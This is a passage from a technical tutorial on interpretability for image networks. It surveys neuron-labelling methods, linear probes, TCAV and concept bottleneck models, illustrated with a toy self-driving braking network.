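When the list left out the category names, the longer list gave more accurate labels. Oikarinen and Weng used a language model to score how close each label was in meaning to the correct name, with 1 for an identical meaning. The average was 0.42 with 3,000 common words, 0.53 with 20,000 and 0.97 with the category names themselves. For a driving network, adding a few hundred traffic terms to the list might therefore help more than adding thousands of ordinary words. Adding them only requires editing a text file.

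The method is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in just under 4 minutes on one graphics card. Network Dissection took more than 4 hours on the same hardware, not counting the work of marking the images.

The method's main weakness is that it averages activations over the whole image, which discards their position. If the images that activate a neuron share a background as well as an object, the method can't distinguish which one the neuron responds to. It gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably responds to stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably responds to blue. It missed a neuron for white backgrounds. In a driving network, it could easily mix up neurons for bicycles and cycle lanes. It also inherits CLIP's gaps, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may not work on specialised material such as astronomical images.

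### Drawing labels from a knowledge base

A word list doesn't record how its words are related. If a neuron is active for bicycles, motorcycles and scooters, the best label may be a more general term that covers all three. Concept Induction looks for such terms in a hierarchy of classes. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues used a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia.

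The method compares images that activate a neuron with images that don't, using the objects people have labelled in each. A reasoning program then searches the hierarchy for a class that covers the first group and excludes the second. If the first group shows bicycles and motorcycles and the second shows cars, the program could return "two-wheeled vehicle". The search follows formal logic, so an engineer can check why it chose a class. An engineer can't check CLIP-Dissect's choices this way, because it relies on CLIP, itself a neural network, to make the match.

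A neuron can be active for things its label doesn't cover, so Dalal and colleagues attach an error margin to each label. The margin gives the likelihood that the concept is present when the neuron is active.

They report that Concept Induction performs competitively with CLIP-Dissect on a scene classifier. But people found labels from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model given the same task, easier to understand than those from Concept Induction. Labels written by people were better still. Labelled objects are still needed, even with the huge vocabulary. If nobody has marked the cycle lanes in the images, the reasoning program cannot detect them.

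### Writing descriptions instead of choosing words

Some neurons need a phrase, rather than a single word, to describe them. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) gives the example of a neuron that is active on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone. Neither "grass" nor "animal" would be a good label for it.

The paper's method, MILAN, trains a captioning model to write such phrases. For each of about 20,000 units from seven image networks, the researchers showed three people the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked them to describe what the regions had in common. The captioning model learned to predict these descriptions, and a separate language model learned how common each description was overall.

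For a new neuron, MILAN generates up to 50 candidate descriptions and ranks them with a formula of the same form as the one above, but with λ set to 0.2. Its second term penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron.

The approach depends heavily on the collected descriptions. *CoSy* (2024) notes that this limits MILAN on tasks that the dataset doesn't cover. Given unfamiliar concepts, MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it missed the cupcakes when describing a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. An engineer who wanted good descriptions of a driving network might first have to pay people to describe thousands of its neurons.

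The original evaluation compared MILAN's descriptions with human descriptions that MILAN hadn't seen in training, using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25. On the same data, *DeViL* (2023) reports an average of 0.382 for its own method, 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, a general captioning method.

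Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, give a good reason not to read much into such scores. They measured how closely labels resembled the human descriptions in this dataset and found that labeling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than all the real methods. They suspect the people who wrote the descriptions disagreed so often that a vague word was the safest match.

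Their own method, Describe-and-Dissect, avoids training a new model by combining three existing ones. It works as follows:

1. It crops the most activating images around the active regions and adds the crops to the probe images.
2. A captioning model describes each of the images that now activate the neuron most, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) summarises what the captions share in five candidate labels.
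3. An image generator produces ten new pictures for each candidate. The method runs all 50 through the network and ranks them by how strongly they activate the neuron. It picks the label mainly by whose pictures rank highest, while also checking that they resemble the original images.

The third step can catch a coincidence in the probe images. If every bicycle in them is on a cycle lane, the captions might suggest both "bicycle" and "cycle lane". The image generator can produce an empty cycle lane, and a neuron that responds to bicycles should respond weakly to it. In a smaller test, this step raised the average human rating of the labels from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, so the labels were rated almost as highly without it.

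Bai and colleagues then compared four methods. Online raters saw the ten images that most activated each of 800 neurons in ResNet-50, rated the four methods' labels from 1 to 5, and picked the best one.

| Method | Possible labels | Main requirement | Average rating | Picked as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Fixed set of concepts | Images with marked regions | 3.14 | 12.7% |
| MILAN | Any phrase | Human descriptions for training | 3.21 | 13.3% |
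| CLIP-Dissect | Any word list | CLIP | 3.67 | 23.1% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Any phrase | Captioner, language model and image generator | 4.15 | 50.9% |

A second network gave similar results. MILAN can write any phrase and still scored below CLIP-Dissect, so a free vocabulary isn't enough to produce good labels. Bai and colleagues also replaced their captions with words from a fixed list of 20,000. The labels became only slightly worse on the final layer, where the right answers are short category names, but they found that single words were much more limiting in the middle layers.

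The comparison somewhat favours Describe-and-Dissect, because its own procedure selected the images that raters saw, and they saw only those that produced the strongest responses. Network Dissection's 3.14 is also a weaker score than it looks. In an earlier crowdsourced study with a similar five-point scale, Oikarinen and Weng gave some neurons random labels, and these still averaged 2.61. Even so, Describe-and-Dissect's lead is large, and it held for both networks.

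### Letting an agent run experiments

Describe-and-Dissect always follows the same three steps, whereas MAIA, an agent introduced by Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, lets a vision-language model decide what to test next. The agent writes short Python programs that can retrieve a unit's most activating images, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on any of them. After each experiment, it looks at the results and revises its hypothesis. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label learned features and the units of concept bottleneck models, and includes its instructions to the agent.

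For neuron 2, the agent might start with the top images, see bicycles and a motorcycle, and guess "two-wheeled vehicle". It could then generate an image of a car wheel by itself and edit the motorcycle image to replace the wheels with skis. If the lone wheel produces a high activation and the motorcycle on skis a low one, "wheel" is the better label. None of the other methods described so far would run this comparison, because it depends on the first guess.

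Such an experiment gives stronger evidence than a match with existing photographs, where bicycles, riders and roads tend to appear together. But the image editor may change more than the agent's instructions specify. If it also replaces the road under the skis with snow, a drop in activation could come from the missing road.

The agent needs a lot of compute because it studies one unit at a time. *AnyBottle* allows it up to 25 rounds before it must answer, so labelling all 8,192 features of the aircraft SAE from the previous section could take more than 200,000 rounds. Each round calls a vision-language model and often an image generator. It makes more sense to label every unit with a fast method and save the agent for the few units that seem to affect braking.

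The choice of vision-language model also matters. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which builds on MAIA, notes that MAIA's original code used an early version of GPT-4 with vision. The newer agent can use newer models, write more flexible programs and reuse results from earlier experiments. The tools don't depend on a particular model, so an engineer can switch to a better one without collecting new data.

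### Expressing an image directly in words

The methods above start with an unnamed unit and look for its label. Two others describe an image using directions that already have names.

SpLiCE does this with CLIP. It turns a list of words into embeddings and writes an image's embedding *z* as a short weighted sum of them. If *c*ⱼ is the embedding of word *j*, it looks for weights *w*ⱼ of zero or more that minimise

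‖*z* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *c*ⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

This is the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity as in an SAE, except that the directions are fixed word embeddings. Suppose CLIP had only two dimensions, with "bicycle" at (1, 0), "person" at (0, 1) and "cyclist" at (0.71, 0.71). An image embedding of (0.71, 0.71) equals 1 × "cyclist", but also 0.71 × "bicycle" plus 0.71 × "person". The penalty favours the first answer because its weights add up to 1 instead of 1.42. If "cyclist" weren't on the list, SpLiCE would return the other two words, and the answer wouldn't show whether the person was on the bicycle or standing next to it.

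SpLiCE needs no labelled images or extra training, but it describes CLIP's embedding of an image, so it applies to a driving network only if that network uses CLIP's image encoder or something that shares its embedding space. A related method, Discover-then-Name, first trains an SAE on CLIP, then names each learned feature after the word whose embedding is closest to the feature's direction.

The other approach uses labels from a language model. Researchers have already trained SAEs on several language models and labelled the features. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same labels can describe images. The paper studies models that answer questions about pictures. In these models, an image encoder turns each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers, a simple layer called a projector converts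 these lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

They left the image encoder and the language model unchanged and trained only the projector. Besides learning to produce good answers, it had to produce patches that the text SAE could rebuild accurately:

loss = answer error + average of ‖SAE(*e*) − *e*‖²

Here *e* stands for a patch's activations inside the language model. If the text SAE can rebuild *e* well, the features it uses, which are already labeled, should describe the patch. A patch showing a dog could then activate the existing "dog" feature. A language model judged whether the most active features matched something in the image. The match rate more than tripled on average compared with ordinary training.

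The method saves a lot of work. Kravets and colleagues estimate that if the SAE of even a fairly small language model were updated to handle images, relabeling the features alone would take about half a million requests to another language model. Training the projector still took about 1.3 million examples, and it had mixed effects on the quality of the answers. The smallest model generally got slightly worse, while one of the larger ones improved on most benchmarks.

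How accurately a label located its object depended on the image encoder. For features that named a visible object, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the patch where the feature was most active lay inside the box around that object. It did 93% of the time with DINOv2 as the encoder and the smallest language model, but only 20% of the time with CLIP, where a "cat" feature could easily be most active on the background. For a self-driving car, it matters whether a "pedestrian" label falls on the lane or the pavement, so an engineer would have to test the encoder before trusting a label's position.

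They also changed individual patches by subtracting or adding a feature's direction, for example to make the model describe a running dog as a running cat. Their method beat the best approach based on image features alone by 35% at removing objects and 47% at replacing them. This is evidence that the borrowed labels are related to how the model uses the patches.

But the vocabulary is limited to features that the SAE learned from text. A visual pattern that people rarely write about, such as the way headlights smear on a wet windscreen, may have no matching feature. The labels also describe a system with a newly trained projector, so they don't show what the image encoder represented before the projector was trained. A driving network without a language model has no ready-made labels.

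### How the probe images limit the label

The probe images, like the vocabulary, limit what a method can find. If none of them contain a fallen crate, the method can't reveal that a unit responds to fallen crates.

Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect by labelling the same final-layer neurons with different probe images. CLIP-Dissect found the exact category name 95% of the time with photographs similar to the classifier's training images, but only 46% of the time with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures from other categories. CIFAR-100 has no dogs or birds, yet the method correctly named 46 of the 118 neurons for dog breeds and 22 of the 59 for bird species. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP and the neurons both scored these pictures as slightly more heron-like than the rest. A method that needs marked regions can't do this,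 because the pictures contain no heron pixels to compare with.

The probe images can also lead to misleading labels. Bai and colleagues examined a network that classifies satellite images into ten types of land, using both satellite images and ordinary photographs as probes. Describe-and-Dissect gave 42% of the neurons in one layer a label related to fishing. Removing all of these neurons did not change accuracy for any type of land, probably because they respond to something in the ordinary photographs and are rarely active on satellite images. Neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" made up another 30% of the layer, and removing them cut average accuracy from 95% to 24%.

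An engineer studying a driving network should therefore take most of the probe images from the car's own cameras, and include night, rain and unusual objects on the road. Ordinary photographs can still show whether a unit responds to something the cameras have never recorded, but a label based only on them may be unrelated to how the car drives.

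## Testing whether the network uses a concept chosen in advance

With the labelling methods, researchers start with a unit and look for a word that describes it. An engineer whose car failed to brake for a cyclist already has a concept to test, "bicycle". The engineer needs one test for whether the driving network represents bicycles and another for whether it uses that representation to brake.

### Linear probes

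A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer. The engineer runs the network on images with and without bicycles, records the activations *a*, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe computes

*p* = *w* · *a* + *b*

and answers "bicycle" if *p* is above zero. Training adjusts only the probe's weights *w* and offset *b*, so the network stays as it was. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network.

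For the five driving images, a probe with weights of 0.6 on neuron 2 and 0.8 on neuron 4 and an offset of −2 gives 1.0 and 0.5 for the two cyclists and a negative number for everything else, so it classifies every image correctly. But the effect test showed that neurons 2 and 4 have no effect on braking.

A successful probe shows only that a linear classifier can extract the information, not that the network learned to represent the concept. When Alain and Bengio put probes into an untrained network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. An engineer should therefore compare the probe with one trained on an untrained copy of the network. The engineer should also test both on new images, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise a small training set.

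A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because a layer may contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't use. In ResNet-50, probes for the image's category were wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time near the output. Yet the later layers are computed from the pixels, so they can't contain more information about the image than the pixels do.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

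To find out whether a concept affects the output, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It works as follows:

1. The engineer collects images of the concept and a set of random images. For one concept, arms, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
2. A linear probe learns to separate the two sets at one layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector *v*, a direction that points towards the concept images.
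3. For each image of the class under study, the method calculates how fast the class score *h* would change if the activations moved slightly along *v*. This is the directional derivative:

 *S* = lim(ε→0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

4. The TCAV score is the fraction of those images for which *S* is positive.

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the class score changes with each neuron. The driving network has a brake score instead, equal to 2 times neuron 3 minus 0.5 times neuron 1, so the gradient is (−0.5, 0, 2, 0). Multiplying it by the "bicycle" vector (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) gives zero, so moving towards "bicycle" leaves the brake score unchanged. Multiplying it by a vector along neuron 3, which signals an object in the lane, gives 2, so moving in that direction raises the brake score.

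In this tiny network the gradient is the same for every image, but in a real one it varies. Suppose an engineer tests a "bicycle" vector on 200 images for which a real driving network brakes, and the derivative is positive for 150 of them. The TCAV score is then 150/200 = 0.75. Because any set of images produces a vector, even a meaningless set, the engineer should compare this score with the scores of vectors trained on random images in place of the bicycles. The bicycle score is worth investigating if the random vectors stay close to 0.5, but it isn't evidence about bicycles if they typically score between 0.7 and 0.8.

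Kim and colleagues retrain the concept vector, typically 500 times, using new random images each time, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test ruled it out.

The researchers also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They wrote captions such as "cab" or "cucumber" into photographs and trained four networks, replacing the correct captions with random words at a different rate for each. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on photographs without them. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less trustworthy, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. By contrast, when 50 people looked at heatmaps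 from two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

The scores can also help explain a network's errors. One network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded the mildest cases too high. A type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade had a fairly high score for the mildest grade, and a doctor who was consulted said she would like the network to give that sign less weight.

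### Why more images may not settle the score

The concept vector depends on which random images the engineer happens to draw. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that its variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. But a stable vector doesn't guarantee a stable score. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the derivative for one image as a normally distributed number with mean μ and variance σ²/*N*, where *N* now counts all the images used to train the vector. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of a positive derivative is

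Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

If the concept has no effect, μ is zero and the probability is one half, however large *N* becomes. In the driving network, the "bicycle" derivative was zero only because the vector had weights of exactly zero on neurons 1 and 3. With real images, those weights would differ slightly from zero, and the derivative would be slightly positive or negative. Since the gradient is the same for every image, all 200 images would get the same sign, and the TCAV score could change from 0 to 1 when the engineer retrained the vector.

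Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with Φ(*S*/τ), where τ is how much the derivative typically varies between vectors. If τ is 0.05, a derivative of 0.01 counts as 0.58 and one of 0.15 as 0.999. A concept with no effect then tends to score around one half instead of flipping between extremes. They also recommend training one vector on all the images rather than dividing the images among several vectors and averaging the scores.

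### Layers, related concepts and position

These corrections deal with noise, but a stable concept vector can still be misleading. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), using photographs and artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes. For the artificial images, they knew which properties determined the right answer.

They found that two layers can give opposite answers. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another, although probes could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested. To see how common this is, they scored the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split, to 1, for full agreement. The average was 0.84 on the artificial images and 0.87 on photographs, but 23% of the concept-class pairs for the artificial images and 14% for the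 photographs scored 0.5 or less. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several. *GCAV* (2025) instead builds one global vector for the concept and translates it back into each layer. If the layers do represent different aspects, a single vector could hide important differences between them.

A concept vector can also pick up related concepts, which researchers call entanglement. In one set of artificial images, only triangles could be red. A network trained to recognise striped triangles then had a high TCAV score for "red" as well as for "striped" and "triangle", because the "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle". The network probably didn't rely on colour, since it correctly recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images.

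The same thing happens in the driving network. A simple way to compute a concept vector is to subtract the average activations of the other images from those of the concept images. Comparing the two cyclist images with the other three gives (−0.63, 0.92, 0.75, 1.43). The derivative is now about 1.8, which makes "bicycle" appear to trigger the brakes, because only the cyclist group contains an object in the lane and the vector includes that difference. Comparing the cyclist at the kerb with the motorcycle and pedestrian at the kerb gives (0, 0.5, 0, 0.9), and the derivative returns to zero.

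Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem on a skin-cancer classifier. They pasted a microscope-lens artefact into test images, making it increasingly common among the melanomas. The artefact was absent from the training images, so the classifier couldn't have learned to rely on it. Yet the linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance as its correlation with melanoma increased, and the scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high throughout.

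Their own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and splits the variation in a layer's activations among them, the correct answer and an unexplained remainder. When two concepts could explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one that contributes more. In the last two layers of the clean classifier, ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation to the artefact. For classifiers trained with the artefact in up to 90% of melanoma images, its share at the output rose to 43%. The clean classifier's early layers did encode the artefact, but later layers filtered it out, so an engineer who probed only an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it.

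ICON needs images annotated for every concept, and it measures variation in the activations without changing them. If much of that variation remains unexplained, an important concept may be missing from the list, or the network may encode a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture.

A concept vector can also depend on position. If all the example images show stripes on the left, the vector represents "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues made use of this with a network that had to recognise striped triangles only on the left. Vectors for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. A later method, Visual-TCAV, averages the vector over all positions (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*). Averaging prevents accidental dependence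 on position, but a bicycle's position often matters for a self-driving car. An engineer could train separate vectors for bicycles in the lane and at the kerb.

When Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a melanoma classifier, they found little of the analysis reliable. The vector for "regular" blood vessels was most similar to the one for "irregular" vessels, so they didn't trust either. A ruler in the picture seemed to make a malignant diagnosis more likely in one layer and less likely in another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes TCAV as still largely a research tool in that field.

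### Changing the activations

A directional derivative predicts the effect of a tiny change, so it can be zero for a concept that matters only above some threshold. In an intervention, the engineer makes a larger change to a unit and runs the rest of the network to see how the output changes. The engineer can remove the unit by setting it to zero, replace its value with its average, or amplify it. The table shows the brake score after each intervention on neuron 3, whose average over the five images is 0.3. The car brakes when the score is above zero.

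| Image | Unchanged | Set to 0 | Set to its average | Raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the lane | 2.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Cyclist, motorcycle or pedestrian at the kerb | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Empty road | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

As in the effect test, setting the neuron to zero stops the car from braking for the cyclist in the lane. Replacing a unit's value with its average is meant to remove what it signals about a particular image while keeping its usual level. Here, that replacement causes the same false braking at the kerb as in the SAE example, but the car still brakes for the cyclist in the lane, so the neuron looks unnecessary. The neuron is either 0 or 1.5 in these images, so its average of 0.3 signals a faint object in the lane, which none of the images contains.

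Setting a neuron to zero isn't always safer than setting it to its average. Neuron 1 never falls below 0.2 in the five images. Setting it to zero raises the score for objects at the kerb from −0.4 to 0, which is the braking threshold, while setting it to its average of 0.88 leaves every decision unchanged. A better replacement for either neuron would be a value recorded from a comparable real image, such as the same road without the cyclist.

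Amplifying a unit shows what it can do, which may differ from what it normally does. Raising neuron 3 by 0.5 makes the car brake on an empty road, but the neuron plays no part in the network's usual response to that image. Large increases can also push activations far outside their normal range, so Nicolson and colleagues scale down concept vectors before adding them to activations.

Engineers should also check whether the editing procedure itself changes the output. One way to erase a concept is to leave its word out of a SpLiCE description and rebuild the activations from the remaining words. Canizales and colleagues found that for VGG19, an image classifier, rebuilding the activations often changed the prediction even when they had erased nothing, so they dropped the method for that network.

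ConEx, from Elisha and colleagues, makes the change in regions of the image. It builds a list of visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in images. From those regions it computes concept vectors by subtracting averages, as in the driving example. The vectors then show where the network detects each concept in a new image. To measure a concept's importance, ConEx blanks out those regions and compares the class probability before and after:

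importance = (*p* − *p*′) / *p*

If blanking out the beak lowers the probability of "blackbird" from 0.9 to 0.6, the beak's importance is 0.33. Elisha and colleagues warn that filling regions with zeros creates artificial edges, and they avoid it when computing the concept vectors. But the importance score still uses zeroed regions, so some of the drop may come from the blanking itself. The concept maps work only for convolutional networks. For transformers, ConEx produces concept vectors but can't yet show where in the image a concept contributed.

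### Finding sets of concepts

Changing one concept at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a network brakes if it detects either brake lights or a stopped vehicle, and an image contains both. Erasing either concept alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to make the network brake. An engineer who ran only these two tests would wrongly conclude that neither concept matters.

Canizales and colleagues solve this by searching for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that keeps the output unchanged when all other concepts on the list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set that changes the output when it is erased. "Smallest" means that no concept can be left out of the set without losing this effect. In the example, "brake lights" and "stopped vehicle" are each an abductive explanation, and the two together form the only contrastive one. If the network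 needed both concepts in order to brake, each would be a contrastive explanation, and the two together would form the only abductive one.

One test translates an image classifier's activations into CLIP's embedding space, erases a set of concepts there, translates the result back and runs the rest of the classifier. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, and for some deer, "forest" was. These results are reasons to test the classifier on a ship in open water and a deer on a road.

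With 200 concepts there are 2²⁰⁰ possible sets, too many to check, so the search uses a shortcut. It assumes that once the remaining concepts reproduce the network's original output, restoring an erased concept never changes that output. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for this in their classifiers, but a driving network could easily violate it. It might brake for "pedestrian" but not for "pedestrian" and "billboard" together, because the person is only in an advertisement.

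Even with the shortcut, a single image can have thousands of explanations. For satellite images of lakes that one classifier mistook for pasture, one combination of search and erasure methods found more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image on average. The researchers therefore counted how often each explanation recurred across images that produced the same behaviour, and found that a few short explanations covered most of those images.

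Whether a concept counts as "sufficient" also depends on which concepts are listed. One of their erasure methods removes only the parts of the activations that line up with the listed concepts. If the list for a driving network included "bicycle" but not "cycle lane", "bicycle" could appear sufficient for braking even though the painted lane, which the method had not erased, also contributed to the decision.

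## Building the concepts into the network

The tests so far look for a concept in a network that wasn't trained to represent it. A concept bottleneck model doesn't need this search because it computes its decision only from scores for named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea and gave it its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

### From image to concepts to decision

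The model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns an image *x* into one score per concept, and the second, *f*, turns the scores into a decision, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Koh and colleagues build it from an ordinary network by giving one layer one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept.

Suppose a driving network scores three concepts from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and brakes when this sum is above zero:

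brake score = 2 × "red light" + 1.5 × "stopped vehicle" + 3 × "cyclist" − 2

At dusk, a cyclist is ahead, but the network outputs 0.1 for "red light", 0.2 for "stopped vehicle" and 0.05 for "cyclist". The brake score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 − 2 = −1.35, so the car does not brake. The engineer can see that the cyclist score is wrong and correct it to 1. The brake score becomes 0.2 + 0.3 + 3 − 2 = 1.5, and the car brakes. The fault therefore lies in detecting the cyclist, and the engineer found it without a probe or an erasure.

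Training requires images labelled with both the right decision and the right concepts. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

loss = decision error + λ × (sum of the concept errors)

With a small λ, training prioritizes the decision over the concepts, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network. In sequential training, *g* learns the concepts first, then *f* learns to make the decision from *g*'s scores. In independent training, *f* learns from the correct concept labels instead, and the two parts are connected afterwards.

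Koh and colleagues compared these schemes on two tasks. One was to recognise 200 bird species through 112 attributes such as wing colour. The other was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3 through ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs.

| Model | Birds: wrong species | X-rays: typical error in grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
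| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays, where radiologists already define the grade by those findings. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to match the ordinary network. The concept scores were wrong for about 3% of the bird attributes, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network. An engineer who knows the concepts in advance therefore does better to train the network to use them than to look for them in a trained network.

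Concepts can also protect against some shortcuts. When Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test, the ordinary network was wrong 62.7% of the time and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute isn't tied to a single background.

In tests of corrections, a program replaced the model's concept scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. People would probably gain less, since they make mistakes that the program did not, and the dermatologists and blackjack players in the study by Furby and colleagues gained much less from their own corrections. In an x-ray model trained with a λ of only 0.01, even perfect corrections made the grades slightly worse.

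### Getting concepts without labelling every image

The bird dataset has 112 attributes and 11,788 photographs, so it needs about 1.3 million concept labels. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise in these labels by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labeled every crow as having them. This method doesn't work for a driving dataset, because whether "stopped vehicle" is true can change from one second to the next.

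*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) traces how later methods reduced the labelling in stages. A post-hoc bottleneck starts from a trained network. The engineer collects a few example images per concept, computes a concept activation vector from them as in TCAV, and trains a new decision layer on the scores along those vectors. If the network is CLIP, the vision-language model, words can replace the example images. In a label-free bottleneck, a language model writes the list of concepts, and a technique based on CLIP-Dissect connects them to networks other than CLIP.

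A language model that has not seen the images can propose concepts that no image could show. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" on a list for skin lesions, and *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) reports "loud music" on another. The VLG-CBM method checks each proposed concept with an object detector that accepts any phrase. The detector searches the training images for the concept and draws a box around each match. The method discards concepts that never get a confident box and trains the concept layer on the rest.

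*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order by finding and naming the features of an SAE trained on CLIP before training a decision layer on them. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from an SAE trained on CLIP, but a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, names each feature from the images that activate it most. A language model then scores the candidates, and the method drops those that are hard to see or merely describe the background.

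Both methods depend on CLIP, so they can't use what a specialised network has learned. De Santis and colleagues, working at the Polytechnic University of Milan and MIT, apply the same order to any trained image network:

1. They train an SAE on the network's activations and remove features that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, sees ten images that activate a feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't. It proposes a name, which may not be the name of a class.
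3. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images, half of which activate the feature.
4. A new concept layer learns from these marks, and a simple decision layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores.

The third step trains a new layer even though the SAE already provides a value for each feature, because De Santis and colleagues treat a feature's name as a hypothesis about the feature. Training the layer on images marked for "control knob" ties the score to that phrase rather than to whatever the original feature responds to.

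They compared methods with only about five concepts contributing to each prediction:

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | too costly |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, better of two versions | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |

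Extracting the concepts from the network closed most of the gap, leaving 3 to 7 percentage points. Discover-then-Name had to use CLIP instead of the specialised networks, so its figures are low partly because it started from a different network. In MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), De Santis acknowledges that black-box models still perform better.

The new method used 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet. Naming and marking them cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet. Because the cost grows with the number of concepts, naming and marking a few thousand for a driving system would still be cheap by the industry's standards.

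The explanations can help trace an error. The model misclassified one skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that score to zero corrected the prediction. It is harder to tell how reliable the scores are in general. An image with a skin concept scored higher than one without it about 81% of the time, but the labels for which images had the concept came from GPT-4.1.

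### How other information gets through

The bottleneck is supposed to pass on only the named concepts. But a score between 0 and 1 can carry other information too, and during training the network may learn to include anything that improves the decision, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose a fallen crate lies in the lane. The right decision is to brake, but the driving network has no score for crates, and all three correct concept values are 0. The table compares two sets of scores the network could learn to produce for this image. Each error is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right answer. The probability of braking is 1/(1 + e^(−brake score)).

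| | Red light | Stopped vehicle | Cyclist | Brake score | Decision error | Sum of concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without leakage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −1.35 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| With leakage | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.30 |

With λ at 2, leakage raises the total loss from 2.34 to 3.19, so training discourages it. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, leakage lowers the loss from 1.58 to 0.60, so the network learns to indicate a crate by partly raising two unrelated scores.

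Checking the accuracy of the concepts would not reveal this, because every score is below 0.5 and counts as a correct "absent". The car also brakes for the crate, as it should. But if an engineer sees a cyclist score of 0.45, finds no cyclist in the image and corrects the score to 0, the brake score falls to −1.13 and the car no longer brakes.

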